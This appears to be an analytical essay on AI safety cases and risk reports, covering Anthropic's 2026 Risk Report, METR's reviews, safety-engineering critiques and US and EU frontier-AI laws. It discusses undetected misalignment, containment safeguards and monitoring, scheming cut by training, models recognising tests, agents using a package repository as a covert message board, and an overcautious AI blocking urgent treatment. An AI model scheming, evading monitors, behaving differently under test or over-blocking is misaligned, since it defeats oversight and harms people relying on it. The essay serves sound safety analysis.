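Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. The first is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Three concern behaviour, including a claim that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Two concern safeguards. The other two are that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

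The safeguard claims are weakest when misalignment is unknown and affects the model in every context, which is when containment matters most. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in that case, compared with "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts.

Words like these are hard to compare with a threshold because the result depends on the probabilities they stand for. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that a model has this misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would contain it. The chance that the model has this misalignment and the safeguards would fail is then 0.4%, four times the example threshold. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% instead, the chance is 0.04%, below the threshold.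 Both figures are upper limits on the risk by this route, since a misaligned model might never try anything catastrophic.

Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. This is at most a small step towards a deference argument, and a weak one as long as Claude's own trustworthiness is in question.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic rated the overall misalignment risk as low in August, up from very low in February. The filters, which are meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, and no one noticed during those eleven months. They guard against misuse rather than misalignment, but the lapse shows that a control argument can rely on a safeguard that isn't running.

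In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

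The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is limited evidence about how well the safeguards work, though better evidence about the argument. If the low rating depends mainly on inability, it will no longer be justified as models improve, unless the evidence for control or trustworthiness gets stronger first. The evidence for trustworthiness has a known weakness, which is that a model's ability to recognise tests might undermine the alignment assessment. This was the main disagreement METR (2026) had with an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which it reviewed in March. Anthropic's August report lists the same possibility among its limitations.

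### What safety engineers object to

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather guard an AI system than trust it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they worry that AI developers draw the system's boundaries too narrowly and say too little about which risks are tolerable. They also think the developers' methods lack a theory that would justify confidence in how a model behaves.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases instead rest on the claim, made at release, that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and her colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not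 because the planes didn't crash in tests.

This matters for containment because some of the most effective limits are easy to impose only if designers choose them early. OpenAI's shared package repository was a design decision, and by the time its agents were using it as a message board, the company could only patch it. The criticism applies less to Anthropic's August report than to earlier work, because that report covers both how Anthropic trained the models and how it monitors them in use.

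Feakins and colleagues also want a named person to be responsible for the risk that remains. They cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a training method reduced scheming, or pursuing hidden aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A safety engineer would record the remaining risk in a hazard log, and the named person would either accept it or fund work to reduce it further.

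A British rule requires companies to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing each risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this rule could also help with existential catastrophe, whose severity seems infinite, so that even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. It is hard to see how, because if the loss really is infinite, no cost of preventing it is disproportionate, and the rule would forbid the system. Someone would still have to decide what probability of catastrophe to accept.

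Clymer and other AI researchers recommend that outside experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which criticised safety cases that had become paperwork. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that a second document would be useless. Clymer's group has the better argument here, because a containment argument fails if its author missed one route to harm, and someone whose job is to find that route is more likely to look for it.

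### Judging the whole system

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) argument as an alternative to arguing about models alone. The top level is about balancing safety against other values, such as fairness and people's autonomy. The next level covers the complete system in its setting, including the staff who work with it, followed by the AI model. Habli co-wrote both this paper and the previous one, so the papers' agreement is not independent support.

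One of their examples is a satellite that uses a neural network to spot wildfires. Its designers started from two hazards, missing a real fire and sending crews to a false one. They therefore required the system to place a fire within 200 metres of its true location, alert the emergency services within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Designers can write such requirements for the neural network only if they know what the satellite is for.

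The setting can also show that a sensible limit does harm. Official hospital procedure may require a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug through a drip, but in an emergency a doctor may order the drug verbally and write the prescription later. An AI system that blocked the drug until a prescription appeared on the computer would enforce the official rule but delay urgent treatment. A developer who tested only the model would be unlikely to discover this.

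Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make industries safer. Regulators have adopted them mostly because the idea seems sound. This weakens any claim that copying other industries would make AI developers safe, but it doesn't affect the complaint that a model's harm depends on what people connect it to.

### The developers' side

Developers can fairly answer that a general-purpose model is used in many settings. Habli and colleagues themselves define such a model as one built without explicit consideration of the final system it will be part of. The wildfire designers knew their satellite, but the developer of a coding model doesn't know whether a customer will give the model access to the only copy of a database.

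Developers also have little experience to draw on. Bowman calls Anthropic's document a risk report rather than a safety case because, in other fields, a safety case often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics. AI has no comparable record, and because a new model can behave quite differently from the last, experience with earlier models only partly applies to it. The pilot report came out about five months after Claude Opus 4, the model it mainly concerned.

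The first answer is weaker for agents that developers use themselves. Anthropic's internal agents work in a setting whose servers, staff and permissions it knows, so it could make worst-case claims about what they can reach. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use. If that is right, the greatest danger comes from internal use, which is also the setting the developer is best able to contain.

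When a customer deploys an agent, the developer could state how the model behaves, which tools it was tested with and which limits it needs. The customer could then make the containment argument for its own accounts and data, as a company with an office-supplies agent would have to do anyway.

### What a nuclear or aviation regulator would ask for

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale reactor fire. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals and the operator has to show how it meets them. Nuclear and aviation regulators use different methods, but both would want named hazards, a numerical target, an independent assessment and a duty to keep the case up to date.

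| Demand | Nuclear or aviation practice | Anthropic's reports | US state laws on frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named hazards | Each hazard analysed and tracked | Yes; nine pathways in the pilot report | Developers publish a safety framework |
| Numerical target | Under one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Overall ratings such as "low" | No limit on the probability of catastrophe |
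| Independent assessment | A regulator that can refuse approval | METR's reviews, by agreement | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Duty to update | Until the system is retired | A commitment to report on each model that advances the frontier | Incident reports, and a yearly framework review in California |

METR's four-company pilot shows that outside assessment is still far from fully independent. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without public notice. The companies could not veto the final report, which was an improvement, but they could redact their own non-public information. METR says it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good working relationships affected some of its decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

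Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions. The November review drew on much more internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from it, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the new access. This access addresses much of the complaint that outsiders see too little, but it does not give METR a regulator's power to stop a release.

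The laws are closer to disclosure rules than to a licensing system. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

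*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois statute as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only that a developer followed its own framework, they could approve a company whose framework sets no limit on what its agents can access.
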